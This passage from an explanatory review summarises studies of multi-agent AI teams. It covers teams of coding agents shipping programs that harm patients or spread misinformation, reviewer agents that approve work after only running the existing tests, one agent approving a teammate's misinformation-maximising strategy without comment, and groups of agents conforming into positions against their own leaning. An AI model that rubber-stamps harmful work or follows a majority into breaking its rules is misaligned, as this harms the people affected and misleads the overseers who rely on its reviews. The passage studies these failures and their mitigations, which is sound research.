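The same three behaviours explain much less in the news task. They accounted for 16% of an average gap of 12.4 points, and this share was not statistically significant. Agents noticed harm in about 7% of runs with the standard teams and in no runs with the Mythos Preview teams.

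Much of the gap in the news task may have come from how the agents designed the program. In the earlier study, a single Opus 4.1 usually combined a language model's judgement with fixed rules that filtered out suspicious articles, such as those with headlines in capitals. Teams mostly relied on a language model alone. If no agent's module included such rules, the program could lack them without any agent having seen a problem and ignored it.

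### How far the comparison with bystanders goes

The idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from research on people, including a 1968 experiment by Darley and Latané. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) describes the design, in which a participant faced an emergency either alone with the victim or with one or four other bystanders. The more bystanders there were, the slower and less likely the participant was to help. The usual explanation is that each person expects somebody else to help.

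Some of the agents' behaviour fits this well. In one of Shen and colleagues' news tasks, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a teammate to approve it. The teammate had written a more balanced way of ranking articles, but approved the strategy without comment.

But a bystander knows there is an emergency, whereas many of the coders never ran the finished program and so had nothing to react to. Each coder had also been given one module to work on, while a bystander has no orders to stay out of it. Developers generally want agents to stay within their assigned task, since an agent that rewrites other people's files unasked can do harm too. A closer human comparison might be a contractor who is hired to fit the windows and never looks at the foundations.

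The effect of adding agents is also less clear than the effect of adding bystanders. Shen and colleagues tested software teams of two, four and eight agents. With Opus 4.1, a single agent scored about 0.95 for ethics, while teams scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85 whatever their size. This suggests that most of the drop came from splitting the work at all. With Opus 4.5, however, scores fell as teams grew, so the effect of team size is still an open question.

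Newer agents may be more likely to stay within their own part of the work. In an experiment by Anthropic, large groups of agents built a computer game together. Agents based on two older models often changed the same files and then had to abandon conflicting work. Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by keeping to their own files. This habit would help explain Mythos Preview's large gap in the sepsis task, but not its small gap in the news task.

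Researchers also use these terms in other senses. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses "bystander effect" for agents giving up their own reasoning under pressure from their peers, which can happen even when every agent sees the whole problem. Philosophers and logicians use "diffusion of responsibility" for shared blame. In an example from *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. If both do, each is responsible because it could have saved the fish by not polluting, even if neither was counting on the other.

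### Reviews, group chats and a safety lead

Srinivasan and colleagues tried a range of changes to the standard team. Several were the kind of thing a human manager might try first:

- a group chat in which all nine agents could raise problems
- a review of every module by dedicated reviewers, the other coders or the manager
- the same reviews with instructions to test the safety of the whole system
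- telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system and should fix any safety problem it saw
- telling coders to report safety concerns to the manager, who would decide what to do

None of these closed the gap reliably. Shen and colleagues had already noticed that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. They suspect that having a reviewer can even make things worse, because a coder may check its own work less carefully when another agent will review it. Making every coder responsible didn't work either, as one would expect if agents leave a shared duty to each other.

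Two other changes did better. In one, the manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety document describing what the whole system had to achieve and gave it to every coder. The manager wrote this document before splitting the task. The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the standard team in the sepsis task, with the single agent's advantage for comparison.

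| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |

The lead and the document together were the most reliable arrangement and also raised the scores of the worst tenth of runs. They seem to work in different ways. With a lead, teams tested and fixed the program about as often as single agents did. The document had no such effect, so Srinivasan and colleagues think it made coders more cautious within their own modules. The group chat was unreliable, since it was nearly enough for Mythos Preview but useless for Opus 4.6.

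With both changes, Mythos Preview teams scored about 25 points higher than an ordinary single agent. Some of this gain may come simply from telling agents to care about safety, so the researchers also tested a single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. They counted a team as successful if it scored within the range of the two single agents. More safety costs more money, because each extra patient treated adds $3,500 to the bill. Whether a team with a safety lead made the right choice therefore depends on whether the single agent did, and a hospital with few beds might think it did not.

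In the news task, the combination recovered an average of 8.5 points of the 12.4-point gap, but with Opus 4.6 it recovered only 4 of 12. A safety lead without the document gained 1.5 points on average. If teams rarely notice harm in this task, a lead may not notice it either.

Srinivasan and colleagues also repeated the consulting tasks with teams of 11 or 12 agents, adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command. With Opus 4.1, which again had a clear gap, the ethics lead alone raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a document raised it further. Most other models had smaller gaps. Many runs ended without a proposal or a usable grade, particularly when the instructions put business first, so some comparisons are based on incomplete data.

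*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that a group can rule out shared blame only if one member makes the decision alone, possibly after the others have elected that member. A safety lead doesn't meet this condition, because the other coders can still edit files and so could still have prevented the harm. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't predict their findings, because they measured what agents do, not whom to blame.

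The lead's power to change the work directly is probably important. *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, recounts how investigators of the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle disasters found that safety teams had raised concerns about the faults responsible. The organisations ignored the warnings, partly because they treated safety as a formality. A consulting agent is in a similar position if its colleagues stop emailing it, whereas a safety lead can open the file and correct it. A title alone may do little. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, making one agent the chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it hardly changed the results.

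Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who is accountable and checking the final product against the user's original request. They also suggest using forms with fixed fields to hand off work, so that missing information is easy to spot. In their example, an assistant asks a booking agent for a flight in ordinary prose, and the booking agent guesses the wrong departure airport. With a form, the airport field would be empty and the booking agent would have to ask. A field for system-wide safety limits might stop a manager from leaving them out, but neither study tested this, and an agent can fill in a field and still not act on it.

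### Beyond these models and tasks

Srinivasan and colleagues tested five models, all from Anthropic's Claude family, and every team used copies of a single model. The GPT results in the earlier study are a reason for caution in applying the findings to other models, since the single GPT agent had no advantage for a team to lose. Anthropic researchers worked on both studies, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat them with different models, including the stronger ones released since.

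Both studies also used tasks in which safety and profit conflict. Such tasks reveal the agents' priorities, but they don't show how often teams do harm in ordinary work, where the safe solution may also be the profitable one. In such work a team might have no gap, or one caused entirely by mistakes like the upside-down ranking formula.

The safety lead ran on the same model as the other coders, so the teams improved without retraining. This suggests that much of the problem was how the work was organised, though it doesn't rule out faults in the agents themselves.

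Developers publish little that would help a customer predict any of this. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that system cards, the reports developers issue with new models, contain almost no tests of several agents working together. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to configure the whole team as they intend to use it and run it for many rounds in a controlled environment. Even a short test would have helped with the sepsis program, because running the finished code on the 400 training records would have shown how many patients it was sending home to die.

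## When agents follow the majority

When a team divides up a job, harm can get through because no agent is looking at the whole job. A group can also go wrong when every member faces the same simple choice, because members who follow each other may settle on an answer they would not have chosen alone. This is easiest to see when conventions form, since the aim there is to do what others do.

### How one word wins

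In the naming game, players meet in random pairs and try to say the same word. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play it. At each meeting, both agents picked a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see a record of their last five meetings, but they didn't know they belonged to a group, and they got no reward for agreement across the whole group.

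With all four models tested, the agents in each group ended up using the same letter. When the list was the whole alphabet, the groups always settled on A, a focal point that agents already favoured on their first move. When the list had ten letters, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 had no detectable preference on their first move, yet their groups settled on some letters much more often than others.

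To trace this group bias, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and examined how a Llama 3.1 agent chose in its first three meetings.

| Meeting | Chance of choosing M |
|---|---|
| First | 50.8% |
| Second | 48.7% |
| Third | 56.3% |

The first two figures are not significantly different from 50%. After one meeting, the agent nearly always repeats a letter that matched and drops one that didn't, whichever letter it was. After two meetings, it starts to treat the letters differently. An agent that has failed twice, most recently by saying Q to a partner who said M, chooses M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chooses Q only 45% of the time. Agents then match on M more often, which gives them more reason to use it.

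So the agents had some bias. Each reacted unevenly to a mixed record, but a test of its first choice couldn't reveal this.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions were spontaneous. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best strategy, so the agents may have been reproducing published research from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the models treated the game as having one partner. If every agent had stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would have remained on different letters.

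The reply is more convincing about the bias than about the agreement, because no published theory of the game predicts that M should beat Q. The origin of the bias may not matter much to a developer, because a bias learned from training data is just as hard to find by testing one agent's first move.

### Why the size of the group matters

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) replaced the letters with 11 pairs of socially sensitive words, such as "her" and "his". Because querying a language model for every choice would have been too slow for large groups, the researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories, then used these probabilities to simulate the games. They ran 1,000 games with groups of 24 for each model and word pair.

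Some groups exaggerated a preference their members already had, some developed one although their members were neutral, and some adopted the word their members initially disfavoured. For example, Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" favoured "straight" on their first move, but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". When choosing between "her" and "his", the four models started with nearly identical tendencies, but groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

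Larger groups were more predictable. Luck in the first few meetings can decide which word wins in a small group, but in a large group luck mostly averages out and a slight, consistent bias towards one word decides the outcome. The size at which the same word won every time ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) adds that the balance between luck and bias also depends on how much agents communicate and how strongly they adapt. A developer who tests a group of five and then deploys 500 agents may therefore get a different result.

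Flint and colleagues call a mismatch between individual and group preferences "collective misalignment", whether or not the winning word is harmful. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that the losing word can also be stable. A large group that starts from scratch never settles on it, but a group that already uses it might keep it.

### When a majority becomes a trap

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo and colleagues studied how a group can stay in such a state. They tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing labels. Most pairs were political or social, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", but some were trivial, such as "cats" and "dogs". In the main experiments, each group had 50 copies of one model. At each step, one agent saw which label each of the others supported and chose again. Agents had no memory,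 couldn't see their own previous choices, and gave each other no reasons.

If N_a agents support opinion a and N_b support opinion b in a group of N, the collective opinion is

m = (N_a − N_b) / N

This is 1 if everyone supports a, −1 if everyone supports b and 0 if the group is evenly split. The researchers measured how often an agent chose a at different values of m, and found that one formula fitted almost every model and pair:

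P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1 as support for a grows. The number β measures conformity: at β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high values it nearly always follows a clear majority. The number h is the model's own leaning, which is positive if it favours a. This leaning and the majority's influence cancel out when m = −h, leaving the agent undecided. If h is 0.2, for example, this happens when there is a 60% majority for b.

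To find out where a group settles, count each choice of a as 1 and each choice of b as −1. The average choice is then 2P(m) − 1, or tanh(β(m + h)). The group stays where it is, apart from random variation, when this average equals the current collective opinion:

m = tanh(β(m + h))

Suppose the model leans towards a, so h is positive. The group can get stuck on b if this equation has a stable solution with m below zero. On a graph, the left side is a straight line with a slope of 1 and the right side is the S-curve. A solution is stable if the curve is flatter than the line where they cross, because a small disturbance then shrinks instead of growing. The slope of the curve at a crossing is

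β(1 − m²)

If β is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the line. They cross only once, on the side the model favours, so there is no trap.

When β is above 1, a trap exists if the leaning is weak enough. Increasing h shifts the curve until it only just touches the line on the unfavoured side, and any further increase removes the trap. Where they touch, both have a slope of 1, so β(1 − m²) = 1 and m = −√(1 − 1/β). Substituting this into the equation for m gives the strongest leaning at which a group can still get stuck:

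h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2 this is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27.

| Conformity, β | A trap exists if the leaning is weaker than |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | No trap |
| 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.43 |

For a model with β = 2 and h = 0.2, the formula predicts that if agents start evenly split, about 99% will end up supporting a. If more than about 72% start out supporting b, the group will instead settle with about 94% supporting b. With h at 0.3, the group would end up mostly supporting a from any starting point. Random changes will eventually move a finite group out of a stable majority for b, but this can take a very long time.

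Gemma 3 27B had a trap in over 60% of opinion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 60% and GPT-5 mini in about 30%. Weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B had fewer. When Gemma agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they moved to self-identification. When 90% started on biological sex classification, nearly every group stayed there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups returned to renewable energy from every starting point tested.

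De Marzo and colleagues also tested the boundary directly by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the unfavoured side, using 20 random pairs for each model. The formula correctly identified for which pairs the groups stayed on that side and for which they returned to the favoured side. Temporary outside pressure can also cause a lasting shift if it moves a group into a trap.

These shares measure how many pairs have a trap, not how often groups fall into one. Traps are most common where the leaning is weak, so members of a trapped group may have had little initial preference. The exact shares also depend on the prompt, since rewording the introduction changed β and h enough to create or remove some traps.

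### Who speaks first, and to whom

Agents in these groups met at random or saw everyone's choice at once. In many real systems, agents work in a fixed order. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues argue in their position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), that the way agents are arranged determines safety more than the agents themselves do. They had four copies of a model, acting as a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager, judge 5,760 invented loan applications. Each agent saw the earlier opinions, and the last agent made the decision.

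The researchers then changed only the order in which the agents spoke. Across all 24 possible orders, the approval rate ranged from 36% to 95% with a small Llama model, and from 72% to 93% with one with 70 billion parameters. Approval was lowest when the risk manager spoke first. With the larger models, agents agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors.

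Bajaj and colleagues conclude that larger models make these problems worse. The near-total agreement fits this conclusion, but speaking order had a much smaller effect with the larger Llama model. Changing the order also changed who had the final say, so the experiment doesn't isolate the first speaker's influence.

When the agents judged separately, order no longer had an effect. But with the small model, a fifth agent that combined the four opinions approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. The larger model still distinguished between applicants, approving 75% of those with low scores and 90% of those with high ones. This difference between the models is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the structure matters, not the model.

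In the naming game, who meets whom usually affects the speed of agreement more than the result. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, compared groups in which any two agents could meet with groups in which each agent could meet only some of the others. They analysed 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. In 40 of them, the same word won most games in every kind of network, although agreement took up to 12 times longer when agents had few partners.

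In the two exceptions, GPT-4o agents almost always settled on "tall" over "short" when any agent could meet any other, but on "short" in at least 94% of games when each had four fixed partners. Developers therefore can't assume that the network makes no difference, though it usually doesn't decide the outcome.

### Whether a trapped group is misaligned

De Marzo and colleagues call a group of agents misaligned when it settles against its model's leaning. Such a group has not necessarily broken the developer's rules. Agents that lean towards cats, for example, break no rule by settling on dogs. If the rules require neutrality on gun control, however, a consensus for or against it breaks them, whichever way the model leans.

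The researchers estimated the leaning, h, from choices agents made while seeing other agents' opinions, so it isn't quite what an agent would say alone. They have strong evidence that groups can get stuck in this task, but they don't show that agents which followed a developer's rules when tested alone then broke them in a group.

Following a majority can also be the right thing to do. In the naming game, it is how players score points. On factual questions, other agents' answers are evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers and every agent, working alone, is right 70% of the time. An agent then learns that three others have independently chosen the other answer. The odds that its own answer is right are

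(7/3) × (3/7)³ = 9/49

which is a probability of about 16%, so it should switch. But if two of the three simply copied the third, they add no evidence, and the odds are even. An agent that sees only a list of answers can't tell these cases apart.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured the harms and benefits of following others. They asked 23 models questions, then told them that several other models all disagreed. When the others were wrong, the models gave up 23% of their correct answers on a broad multiple-choice test and 71% on a test of factual recall, usually switching to the others' answer.

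With the most effective existing method for making the models less likely to change their answers, they kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on the multiple-choice test but accepted 15.3 points fewer correct answers from others. Asking them to reason before answering improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects where they could reliably work out the answer themselves.

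Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found that wrong majorities swayed models more than correct ones did. When the group was unanimously wrong, four small models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 63% of the time, compared with 16% when the group was divided. When the group was unanimously correct, they corrected a wrong answer 52% of the time, compared with 33% when it was divided. Part of this difference may arise because the questions a model first got wrong tend to be harder.

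### What would carry over to working agents

Agents doing real work usually have more information than a label and a list of votes. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents judge songs. Each agent chose four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Only some agents saw how many recommendations each song already had.

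In all 13 models, seeing the totals moved agents' recommendations away from their independent choices. Separate groups of agents running the same model also ended up with different hits. When the songs appeared in order of popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did. In an earlier experiment with people, popularity moved back towards independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 groups, but this happened much less consistently with the models. The comparison with people is loose because they listened to the songs and chose how many to try.

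More capable models were less affected, although De Marzo and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as models improve. They found that larger models within a family tended to conform more, but the effect was pronounced in only one of three families. Their agents could examine only the other agents' choices, and the researchers turned off or minimised reasoning in models that offered it. A better model might simply have followed those choices more faithfully. Hussain and Nielbo found no link between a model's size and its conformity, but more accurate models conformed less on multiple-choice questions. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) also found that each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest.

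The risk to working agents is therefore probably greatest when they can't check an answer themselves, for example when they rank job applicants or recall an obscure fact. A coding agent that can run a test has less reason to rely on a vote.

The effects of memory and conversation are harder to predict. An agent that remembers why it reached a view might defend it, but conversation might also expose it to a persuasive bad argument. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, a one-line reason made wrong answers slightly more persuasive, while expressions of certainty made them less persuasive. In the conversations described in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents publicly went along with the group against a private view more than half the time in all eight models, even without instructions to fit in. However, the researchers had assigned those private views, and a model may abandon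 an assigned view more readily than a conclusion it has worked out.

Developers can reduce the risk by having each agent record an answer before it sees the others', and by testing the group with the number and order of agents they plan to use. They can then compare the answers from before and after discussion to see whether agents are correcting each other or just following the majority. Even then, agreement among copies of one model is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent agents, because the copies may make the same mistakes.
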